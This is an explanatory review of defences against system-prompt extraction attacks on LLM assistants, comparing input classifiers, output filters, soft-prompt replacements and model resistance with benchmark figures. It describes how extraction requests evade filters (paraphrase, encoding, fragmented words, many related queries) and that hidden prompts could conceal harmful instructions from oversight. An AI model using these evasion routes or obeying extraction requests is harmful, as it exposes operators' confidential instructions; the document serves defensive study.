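Such questions stop a classifier from learning that a word like "instructions" means an attack. A simple way to set a token's weight is to take the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs in attacks than in harmless messages. If the agency collects equal numbers of both, and "instructions" occurs in 500 attacks and 10 harmless messages, its weight is ln(500/10) = 3.9. With the bias of −2 from the hand-worked classifier, a customer's request for check-in instructions gets a sum of 1.9 and an unsafe probability of 0.87.

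If the agency swaps in harmless questions containing the word until it appears in 500 harmless messages too, the word's weight falls to ln(500/500) = 0, and the probability for the customer's message falls to 0.12. The classifier then has to rely on other features, such as a demand for exact wording.

A separate extraction label also helps, because the agency can give it its own threshold. In GLiGuard, the small guard model by Zaratiana and colleagues, the extra labels can change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe" but never the reverse. Letting both the harm and the attack labels trigger a block raised the F1 score from 93.4 to 98.7 on a set of plainly unsafe prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI's moderation set, where borderline texts caused more false alarms. A higher threshold for the labels that caused most of the false alarms might have kept more of the gain.

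Zaratiana and colleagues also found their model overconfident in early tests, so they added a training term that discourages extreme probabilities. This could make the scores for borderline texts more realistic. But the term depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same effect on a heated argument and a line of symbols when their probabilities match.

### The energy score

The energy score keeps the information about the size of the logits that the softmax discards. For a classifier with the logits u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", it is:

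E(x) = −ln(eᵘ + eˢ)

If a classifier has more labels, the sum has one term for each label. The first two rows of the table are the heated argument and the line of symbols.

| Logits (unsafe, safe) | Unsafe probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8 | 0.88 | −10.1 |
| 2, 0 | 0.88 | −2.1 |
| −1, 9 | Below 0.001 | −9.0 |

The larger logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to that logit with its sign reversed. A large negative energy indicates strong evidence for at least one label. The agency could compute the energy for several thousand real messages, find the value that only 1% of them exceed, and send any message above that value to a slower check.

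Energy does not always track familiarity, because ordinary training does not control energy and any link between the two is a by-product. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. If the correct label is "unsafe", the cross-entropy is 0.13 for both of the first two rows, so training does not favour one over the other.

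The third row shows how energy can fail. If a classifier has learned to treat curly brackets as a sign of safety, a line of symbols full of them might get a large "safe" logit and so have an energy similar to that of familiar text.

### How Meta trained Prompt Guard 2

Developers can gain some control over the energy by including it in training. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, describes a training objective that combines cross-entropy with a penalty for large negative energy on benign prompts. The objective was inspired by a 2020 paper, *Energy Based Out-of-distribution Detection*.

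Suppose the penalty were max(0, −5 − E)², though Meta's formula may differ. A harmless training prompt with logits of 8 for "malicious" and 10 for "benign" has an energy of −10.1, so its penalty would be about 26. With logits of 0 and 2, the penalty would be zero. Training would therefore discourage the classifier from giving harmless training prompts very large logits.

Meta wanted to keep the classifier from overfitting to those examples. An overfitted classifier may treat only texts like its training prompts as harmless, and give a high attack score to a message from a customer who writes differently. The formula alone doesn't guarantee that the penalty prevents this, because the classifier could also avoid the penalty by lowering both logits equally, which would leave every probability unchanged.

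On a private benchmark built from datasets that Meta had not used in training, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard and 97.5% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. The chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless prompt rose only from 98.7% to 99.8%. Recall can improve this much with little change in ranking. If 2% of harmless prompts scored above every attack and the rest scored below, the ranking would still be right 98% of the time, but a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts would catch no attacks.

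Meta credits the new objective for the improvement, but Prompt Guard 2 also had more training data, a new tokenizer and a simpler set of labels, so the published comparison does not isolate the objective's effect.

Meta designed the penalty to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text, and the objective does not train the classifier to flag gibberish or other text just for being unfamiliar. A line of random symbols is correctly labeled "benign" under Meta's definition because it doesn't try to override any instructions.

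An operator can compute the energy from the released model's two logits. But the penalty raises the energy of harmless prompts, which may bring it closer to that of gibberish and make the two harder to separate. The agency would have to test the energy score on its own messages before relying on it.

Meta also changed the tokenizer to resist inserted spaces and fragmented words. Breaking up words can remove the +4 for harmful words in the hand-worked classifier, just as encoding does. A tokenizer that ignores the added spaces recovers the original tokens, so the classifier adds the +4 again. This helps with readable text in an odd form, but an optimised string may contain no broken words to restore.

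Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time. Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. If a customer pastes in a 4,000-token travel document, the guardrail scans eight segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole message would have a 7.7% chance. The agency should set the threshold using the highest segment score from each complete message. It should also overlap the segments so that a short request at a boundary appears whole in at least one.

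Meta advises developers to train the model further on data from their own application, and the large gain from retraining on Raccoon supports this advice. Further training matters even more for an operator with Basque-speaking customers, because Basque is not one of the eight languages in which Meta evaluated the model.

### How AdvGuard links messages

Retraining on single messages does not help when every message is innocent by itself. AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses the earlier messages in a session. It works in four steps:

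1. A DeBERTa classifier trained on extraction requests scores the new message, and AdvGuard blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. If the message passes, a small language model computes its embedding. AdvGuard links the message to the most similar earlier one, provided that their cosine similarity is high enough.
3. Linked messages form groups. AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each group and tests whether the highest total is an outlier.
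4. A graph classifier examines an outlying group. If it labels the group as extraction, AdvGuard blocks further messages in the session.

AdvGuard sets its similarity threshold for linking messages using 10,000 varied harmless queries. It measures each query's similarity to its second-closest neighbour and takes the 80th percentile. It links each message to at most one earlier message. Allowing up to three links raised the false positive rate on school maths problems from 3.4% to 16.4%, because AdvGuard then linked unrelated questions too easily.

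The outlier test is Grubbs' test, which measures how many standard deviations the largest value lies above the mean:

G = (largest total − mean total) / standard deviation

Suppose a session has nine small groups, each with a total similarity of 1, and one group of 30 messages joined by 29 links with an average similarity of 0.8. The large group's total is 29 × 0.8 = 23.2. Across all ten groups, the mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 7.0, so G is about 2.8, which is high enough for the large group to count as an outlier at the 1% significance level that AdvGuard uses.

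A customer who revises one itinerary 30 times would also produce a large total, so AdvGuard needs the graph classifier to tell such work from extraction. The total does not show how the messages connect, so five messages can have the same total whether each resembles the one before it or the other four all resemble the first. The graph classifier receives the strength of each link and which links share a message. On WildChat conversations, the outlier test flagged 6.7% of harmless messages, and adding the graph classifier reduced this to 3.2% without lowering recall.

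The table gives AdvGuard's results from the earlier comparison with Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard. Each range covers the five mixtures of attack queries and harmless prompts.

| Source of the attack queries | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito | 91.1–100% | 0–3.4% |
| PromptFuzz | 93.3–99.9% | 0–3.4% |
| LeakAgent | 94.1–99.5% | 0–2.8% |
| PLeak | 94.4–98.7% | 0–2.8% |

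The improvement is largest for LeakAgent, since Prompt Guard 2 caught only about 35% of the same queries.

AdvGuard caught nearly every attack from families excluded from its training in a test that used balanced sets of about 2,000 query graphs. This shows that its graph classifier can label a completed group of queries from a new family, but it provides little evidence about whether AdvGuard would catch a single message of a new kind. The classifier also never receives the wording of the queries, so two families that read very differently may produce very similar graphs.

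### Before the thirtieth related message

AdvGuard's graph analysis starts only when a group contains 30 related queries. The researchers tried a minimum of 10, but recall became unstable. Until a group reaches 30, the single-message classifier makes every decision, and it missed 31% of the attack queries in the conversation tests.

Only messages that pass this classifier enter the graph. The target model would therefore have answered about 30 related queries before the graph classifier first examined them. An attacker whose queries passed 31% of the time would have sent about 97 by then, and would need only one leak among the 30 answers to succeed.

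Yet AdvGuard's recall in the conversation tests was 100%. This is possible if the researchers count every message in a flagged group as caught, including those the target model had already answered. Such a count is useful for finding attackers, but it overstates how many queries AdvGuard stops.

The false positive rates are also hard to reconcile with the design. A later step cannot unblock a message that an earlier one has stopped, so the full system should flag at least as many harmless messages as the single-message classifier. Yet the classifier flagged 18.3% of harmless WildChat messages and the full system only 3.2%. The lower figure may describe the graph analysis alone, or a set-up in which its result replaces the classifier's. The agency should ask which, because both steps could block its customers' messages.

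The test streams also gave the graph far more material than a real conversation would, because each contained thousands of queries that AdvGuard treated as one session. WildChat conversations average about 12 turns, so most would end before any group reached 30. For a typical customer, AdvGuard would work only as a single-message classifier. It also cannot link separate accounts or sessions, and Nayan and colleagues make no claims about attacks spread across them.

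The adaptive tests with PLeak and LeakAgent are stronger evidence because they compared the extracted text with the true prompt. The two programs recovered 73% to 95% of the prompts exactly when there was no defence, depending on the target model, and at most 1% with AdvGuard, so the queries that got through before the graph analysis began must have been mostly ineffective. The target models were GPT-2 and versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, so the result may not carry over to current models, which can follow more subtle requests.

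AdvGuard adds an average of 33 milliseconds per message. It needs only the users' messages and a reliable way to tell which session each belongs to, so it works with a rented target model.

### Reading the target model with LeakGauge

LeakGauge, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues introduced in August 2026, takes its evidence from the target model's own reaction to a request. The evidence consists of token probabilities, as in perplexity, which the target model computes before it writes an answer. LeakGauge adds a fixed sentence to the end of the prompt, in which the assistant announces that it will give its system prompt. It then records a value for each token of that sentence:

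ℓₜ = ln P(zₜ | x, z₁, ..., zₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, including the user's message, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens of the added sentence. Suppose one of these tokens has a probability of 0.001 after a question about luggage and 0.2 after an extraction request. Its values, the natural logarithms of these probabilities, are −6.9 and −1.6. A neural network with fewer than 500 parameters turns the values for all the tokens into a risk score. If the score is low, the target model answers the original prompt without the added sentence.

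The researchers tested 11 open models with 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They kept 30% of the system prompts and 30% of the attack templates out of training. When both the system prompt and the attack template were new, LeakGauge ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 94.4% to 99.1% of the time, depending on the model. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 87.1% to 96.6% of these attacks.

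These held-out templates came from the same two collections as the training templates. In the harder test, with training on Raccoon and testing on LeakDojo, LeakGauge caught 96.3% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 85.4% for the retrained Prompt Guard 2 and 87.2% for the retrained PIGuard. LeakGauge added about 10 milliseconds per request. LeakGauge's developers ran this comparison on one target model, Llama 3.1 8B.

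A control experiment supports their explanation of why the method works. They replaced the sentence about disclosure with one about planning a weekend trip and retrained the small network. On new prompts and attacks, the ranking score fell by about 18 percentage points on average. Much of the signal therefore comes from the meaning of the added sentence, although the unrelated sentence still performed better than chance.

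Another experiment removed the added sentence and used the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version ranked familiar attacks correctly 95% of the time and new ones only 61%. It had probably learned the surface wording of the training attacks, as a text classifier can.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues also wrote 550 harmless requests that resemble extraction requests. In some, the user pastes in a text and asks for ordinary work on it. In others, the user asks the model to reproduce the user's own text exactly. The table compares two options for the added sentence.

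| What the added sentence states | Target model | Attacks caught | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant will give its system prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6% | 5.6% |
| The assistant will give its system prompt | GLM-5.2 | 84.9% | 22.2% |
| The user is asking for the system prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 89.5% | 8.9% |
| The user is asking for the system prompt | GLM-5.2 | 95.8% | 9.6% |

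A rate of 22.2% would be too high for a filter that blocks messages outright. The sentence about the user's request is clearly better on GLM-5.2. On Llama 3.1 8B, it catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. None of the look-alikes is a question about the assistant, so the test does not show how LeakGauge would treat a customer who asks which refund rules the assistant follows.

LeakGauge needs the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt. An operator that runs an open model can get them from common serving software such as vLLM, but one that rents a model can get them only if the provider returns them. If the provider doesn't, the operator could run a separate open model for detection, but LeakGauge would then measure how that model reacts to a request, and the target model might react differently.

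The small network doesn't always transfer between models either. For the related pairs highlighted in the paper, a network trained on one model ranked attacks correctly 87% to 97% of the time on the other. Some transfers between less similar models were close to chance, so an operator that changes its target model should train and test LeakGauge again. An attacker who knows the detector can also weaken it considerably, so it should not be the only defence.

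If the travel agency rents its target model without access to these probabilities, it can still retrain a message classifier with matched customer questions and log repeated attempts within a session. If it runs its own model, it can add LeakGauge and compare it with the classifier on the same held-out requests, setting the threshold on its own customers' messages.

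## Stopping a leak after the request has got through

Some extraction requests will get past any input filter. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) screened 193 extraction requests with the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 and sent the ones it let through to Llama 3.1 70B. Those requests recovered at least 90% of each of the 88 system prompts in the test.

The operator can still add an instruction to the system prompt, check the answer before the user receives it, or give the model a version of the prompt that makes no sense when copied. Any resistance the developer has trained into the target model also helps.

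### Telling the model to keep quiet

The easiest defence is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to disclose its instructions. Studies disagree about how well it works. Das and colleagues found such instructions effective, but *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) found that one worked in only 18% of cases. Zheng and colleagues tried two versions on four commercial models. A simple instruction made the extracted text 6.0% less similar to the real prompt, and one that described known kinds of attack made it 18.4% less similar. In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, both Llama models still leaked every prompt.

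The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Das and colleagues wrote their attacks by hand and aimed for the exact prompt, while Zhuang and colleagues picked the most revealing of the answers to 193 requests. An instruction that stops most requests can look effective on average and still let one of the 193 through.

Better wording of the protective text may help. Jawad and Brunel use a program to search for text that protects against leaks while keeping the assistant useful. The program needs only the target model's answers, so it also works with a rented model. The protection still depends on the model following the text.

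### Why the instruction loses influence

In 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed an explanation they call attention drift. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Before writing each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that earlier token influences the new one. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one part of the text means less for the rest.

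The researchers compared the average weight on a token of the secrecy instruction, D, with the average weight on a token of the user's request, U:

instruction's share = D / (D + U)

If D is 0.002 and U is 0.006, the share is 25%. The researchers measured this share in the last layer of three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each model, they combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy instructions and 200 extraction requests, which gave 200,000 cases. The share tended to be lower when the prompt leaked than when the model refused, and the difference appeared from the first token of the answer.

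They traced the difference to the way a model computes attention. Each earlier token gets a raw score for how well it matches what the model is about to write. The user's request tends to match slightly better, because the model is about to respond to it. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into weights using exponentials, which enlarges small differences. Most raw scores are negative and contribute little, so the researchers approximate the result from the others:

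U / D ≈ (n₁ / n₂) × e^(m₁ − m₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the shares of request tokens and instruction tokens with a raw score of zero or more, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages of those scores. For leaks on Llama 2 7B, the shares were 1.537% and 1.388%, and the averages were 0.335 and 0.242. A request token therefore gets about 1.2 times as much attention as an instruction token. The same calculation gives 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B.

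That is a modest advantage. In the paper's example of a successful attack, the instruction receives almost no attention. These averages don't explain such an extreme case, but a few tokens with very high scores might.

It is also unclear how much of the drift causes the leak. A refusal often repeats words from the secrecy instruction, so a model that is already going to refuse may attend to the instruction because it will repeat those words. Measuring attention at the first token reduces this problem but does not remove it. The evidence comes from three fairly small open models, and outsiders can't measure attention inside a closed one.

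### Checking the answer for copied text

An output filter does not rely on the target model refusing the request. The simplest kind, an overlap filter, blocks any answer that shares a long enough run of tokens with the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested one with a threshold of five consecutive tokens.

The answer "I never offer refunds over 200 euros without approval" discloses the rule "Never offer refunds above 200 euros without staff approval". The filter passes it because the longest runs they share, "never offer refunds" and "200 euros without", are only three words long. A Spanish translation might share only the number with the rule. Shortening the run the filter looks for to three words would catch the English answer but also block many harmless ones.

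Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that output filters of this kind could not prevent extraction in general. Zhuang and colleagues tested the five-token filter on 264 combinations of model and system prompt, and it protected 42.80% of them. It did worse on larger models, which are better at following requests to disguise the text.

The filter can also block correct answers. On school maths problems, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's score to 5% of its normal level and Llama 3.1 70B's to 38%. The system prompts for this task contained worked examples, so correct solutions probably repeated phrases from them. The travel agency would have the same problem if it checked answers against its whole prompt, because the assistant is supposed to quote the cancellation rules. The agency should check answers only against the lines it wants to protect.

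Deep and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in April 2026. They put three made-up secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker revise its requests over as many as 500 rounds. The two set-ups with an output filter had no leaks in six runs of 5,000 attacks each. (The paper gives the total as 15,000, but six such runs make 30,000.)

However, the filter and the scoring both searched for literal pieces of the prompt, so a paraphrased or encoded secret would have passed the filter and then counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also argue that output filtering is easier than input filtering, because the filter only has to look for a known, finite set of secrets. This is true for exact copies, but a secret can also be described or encoded in many ways. The result is good evidence that a filter can stop verbatim copies, the most convenient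 kind for an attacker. The study did not measure how many ordinary answers the filter blocked.

To catch paraphrases, an operator can compare embeddings or have a second model judge the answer. The embedding check that Jiang and colleagues tested missed leaks in other languages because the embedding model was trained mainly on English text. Deep and colleagues suggest checking for meaning as well as literal matches, and keeping the meaning check where users can't access it, so that an attacker can't manipulate it into passing a leak.

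### How PromptKeeper tests an answer

PromptKeeper, the system by Jiang and colleagues, looks for signs that the system prompt influenced the answer, whatever words the answer uses. It first calculates M, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the real system prompt and the user's message. M is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so a predictable answer has an M close to 0. The target model already computes these probabilities as it writes the answer.

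Before deployment, the operator collects two sets of answers. The model writes one set with the system prompt and the other without it, in response to questions unrelated to the prompt. PromptKeeper computes M for both sets and fits a curve to each. For a new answer, it compares the heights of the two curves at that answer's M:

ratio = height of the "with prompt" curve / height of the "without prompt" curve

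If the ratio is high, the answer resembles those the prompt influenced, and PromptKeeper flags it. The operator sets the cut-off by choosing a tolerance, α, the share of prompt-influenced answers that the test may wrongly pass. Jiang and colleagues mostly set α to 5%.

Suppose M averages −0.4 with the prompt and −1.2 without it, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. With a tolerance of 5%, the cut-off is −0.4 − 1.645 × 0.2, or about −0.73. PromptKeeper would flag an answer with an M of −0.5 and pass one with an M of −1.1.

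In this example, the "with prompt" curve comes from answers to everyday questions, and 95% of those answers lie above the cut-off. If customers ask similar questions, PromptKeeper would flag most of the answers they get, even though the agency wrote the prompt to influence those answers. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report a good balance between secrecy and following the prompt in their own tests. They also found that a higher tolerance made answers follow the prompt more closely, with some loss of secrecy.

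### Answering with a dummy prompt

When PromptKeeper flags an answer, the target model writes a new one using a dummy system prompt. The dummy has about the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions.

A standard refusal would be simpler, but it can reveal information. If the assistant refuses only when an answer comes close to the hidden text, an attacker can learn from a refusal that a guess was good. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email assistant whose prompt contained a word limit. A version that returned nothing when it detected a leak revealed the limit, while the version with the dummy prompt behaved the same whether a guess was right or wrong. Filters that refuse when an answer overlaps with the prompt have the same weakness.

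The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with 79 real prompts from the GPT Store. The scores are embedding similarities on a scale from −100 to 100. In the last column, the attacker asked only ordinary questions and used a trained model to reconstruct the prompt from the answers.

| Defence | Extraction requests | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Secrecy instruction | 90.0 | 89.0 |
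| Embedding check, then a new answer | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt at all | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The last row shows how similar the texts are when there is nothing to leak, so 73 is effectively the lowest score for extraction requests. PromptKeeper reaches that score and is also the only defence in the table that does much against reconstruction from ordinary questions.

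The replacement answer has a drawback for the user, because the model writes it without the operator's instructions. The travel assistant might not follow the rule about which refunds need approval, so the agency would need to enforce that rule in code and should switch off the booking tools for that answer. Like LeakGauge, PromptKeeper needs token probabilities from the target model. If the prompt changes with each request, for instance because the application adds documents to it, the operator needs new curves each time. An application that switches between a few fixed prompts can prepare their curves in advance.

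### Replacing the readable prompt

A model converts each token of its prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. An operator that runs its own model can supply the embeddings directly and use ones that correspond to no words, known as a soft prompt. If the soft prompt makes the assistant behave as it did with the original text prompt, the operator can remove the text, and the model no longer has a readable prompt to copy.

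ProxyPrompt finds such a replacement by adjusting the numbers to reduce two differences at once:

loss = L(original answers, new answers) + L(answer to a request for the prompt, decoy sentence)

L is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the wanted tokens a high probability. The first term keeps the assistant useful on normal questions. The second teaches the model to answer a request for its prompt with an unrelated decoy sentence, which in the experiments was "Stop stealing the prompts!" During training, the researchers add an instruction that encourages the model to disclose its prompt, so the soft prompt has to produce the decoy despite that instruction. They remove the instruction before deployment.

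Converting the numbers back into words loses information, which gives some further protection. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine similarity between a part of the soft prompt and its nearest real token was 0.11 to 0.12, compared with 1 for an ordinary prompt.

Zhuang and colleagues tested 88 system prompts on each of three open models, the 264 pairs mentioned above. They sent the full set of 193 requests and used a trained model to choose the most promising answer. A pair counted as protected if no sentence in that answer matched the meaning of a sentence in the prompt. ProxyPrompt protected 94.70% of the pairs, compared with 42.80% for the overlap filter, the best of the existing defences they tested. ProxyPrompt's 14 leaks all came from classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, and revealed only the general aim of the task.

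The assistants kept between 93% and 101% of their normal performance, depending on the model and task. The operator needs only a few sample questions for the optimisation, since performance was already high with five and improved slightly with 100. The operator can also place ordinary text after the soft prompt, so the travel agency could keep its cancellation rules there and edit them without repeating the optimisation.

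PromptObfuscation and SysVec, both from 2025, use the same basic idea. PromptObfuscation also optimises a soft prompt to reproduce the original behaviour, but has no second term to prevent extraction. Zhuang and colleagues tested a similar version of their own method, and it protected 81.06% of the pairs. SysVec encodes the prompt's effect as vectors and adds them to the model's intermediate layers, so the prompt doesn't appear in the model's input in any form.

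None of these methods stops users working out the assistant's rules from its behaviour. Hiding the prompt can also protect an operator that has something to conceal, and Zhuang and colleagues warn that ProxyPrompt could hide harmful instructions from oversight.

### Keeping the text and strengthening the instruction

AREA, the defence that Yang and colleagues built on their attention analysis, keeps the readable system prompt and its secrecy instruction. It adds a soft prompt of eight tokens directly after the instruction and optimises it for three aims:

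1. On harmless questions, the first token of the answer should give more attention to the instruction and less to the user's message.
2. On extraction requests, the model should give the refusal written in the instruction.
3. On harmless questions, the answers should stay close to those the model gave without the defence.

This also tests the attention explanation. When the researchers removed the first aim, more of the prompt leaked, which suggests that attention to the instruction affects the outcome. Removing the second aim did slightly more damage, so attention is only part of the explanation. Without the third aim, the model produced incoherent text.

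Yang and colleagues compared AREA with other defences on LeakBench, which contains extraction requests, 50 system prompts based on real applications, and about 5,000 harmless questions. GPT-4.1 rated leaks and the usefulness of answers to the harmless questions from 1 to 10. The second row covers four other ways of adding text to the prompt: random tokens, a long meaningless prefix, a fake prompt as a decoy, and a limit on how much the model may quote.

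| Defence | Leak, Llama 2 7B | Usefulness, Llama 2 7B | Leak, Llama 3.1 8B | Usefulness, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | 4.7 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Four other added texts | 5.4–6.1 | 7.1–7.6 | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| SysVec | 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| AREA | 1.6 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

Added text keeps the assistant useful but lets much of the prompt leak. PromptObfuscation and SysVec let almost nothing leak but make the assistant much less useful. AREA leaks slightly more than those two and keeps most of the usefulness. PromptKeeper's result on Llama 3.1 8B is far worse than the one Jiang and colleagues got on the same model. Yang and colleagues say that answers in realistic applications vary too much in probability for PromptKeeper's test to separate them reliably.

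AREA's developers built the benchmark, ran every defence in the table and designed the summary score on which AREA came first. They acknowledge that a different weighting could change how far AREA leads. An operator that cares mostly about secrecy might still prefer SysVec.

The training questions may have put PromptObfuscation at a disadvantage. Following its developers' own case study, the researchers optimised it on TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that have little to do with how a travel assistant should plan a trip. ProxyPrompt, a similar method tested by Zhuang and colleagues, used questions from each task and kept 97% to 101% of normal performance. AREA also used TruthfulQA, but it depends less on the questions because the original prompt stays in place. LeakBench did not include ProxyPrompt, so this table does not show how ProxyPrompt compares with either method.

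The scores are also averages, so AREA's 1.6 on Llama 2 7B could mean that many answers revealed a little, or that about 6% of answers revealed everything and the rest nothing.

AREA held up against requests written to defeat it, with leak scores of at most 1.34. It did less well against a program that kept revising its requests while the researchers picked the best attempts by comparing them with the true prompt. After 90 rounds, the embedding similarity had risen to about 0.67 out of 1, mostly through paraphrases. This test is deliberately pessimistic, because real attackers don't have the true prompt. Giving less weight to usefulness during optimisation recovered some of the protection.

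Optimising AREA took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the other two methods. The operator has to repeat the optimisation for each new prompt. All of these optimised replacements and additions need access to the model's internals, so a travel agency that rents a closed model would have to wait for its provider to offer them.

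### How well target models resist by themselves

Developers also train models to put the operator's instructions ahead of the user's. If this training worked perfectly, a secrecy instruction would be enough. Deep and colleagues tested how long several instructions and an input screen could protect three secrets on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters switched off. The attacker sent ten requests per round. The table shows when the attacker first scored at least 0.9, which requires extracting all three secrets.

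| Defence | Rounds until a severe leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening by fixed patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Explicit priority for the system prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |

None of these defences had leaked all three secrets after 25 rounds, or 250 requests, so a short test would have made them look much stronger. Each had a long run of scores near zero and then failed suddenly. Using all of them together worked better. Without an output filter, the combination leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the worst leak scored 0.10, which is too low to include any of the secrets.

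In a second test, three models ran with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. But each model also played its own attacker, so Claude may have been slower because it was worse at attacking or less willing to attack. The models also had no instruction to protect the secrets, so the test measured how readily they disclose secrets by default.

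In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported that all 41 commercial models they tested had leaked their system prompts. They judged this by whether repeated answers agreed. In the October test with planted codes, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did not leak, which suggests some progress since January.

A public challenge gave a more encouraging result for an older model. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. The assistant's instructions prohibited revealing the secrets in response to anything in an email. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reported in June that all of the roughly 6,000 attempts had failed. The attempts cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use, and Google suspended the assistant's account because it received so many emails.

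The 6,000 failed attempts were not independent, since many people will have tried similar ideas. If they had been, they would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. He also thinks the choice of model probably explains the result, and would like to test weaker models.

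It was also easier to prevent leaks in the challenge than it is to protect a chatbot's system prompt. An email assistant can ignore a stranger's message, but a travel assistant has to answer customers and explain some of its own rules. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in the challenge, disclosed its planted code at least once in the October test. The set-up probably explains the difference in results more than the model does.

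Willison thinks that developers' training has made injection attacks much harder, and points to a short section on them in the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's document describing the model's safety tests. He still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. A model that resists injection may also still reveal its prompt, because an extraction request need not contain an injection. When the travel agency compares target models, it should look for extraction results in their system cards and try to extract its own prompt from each model.
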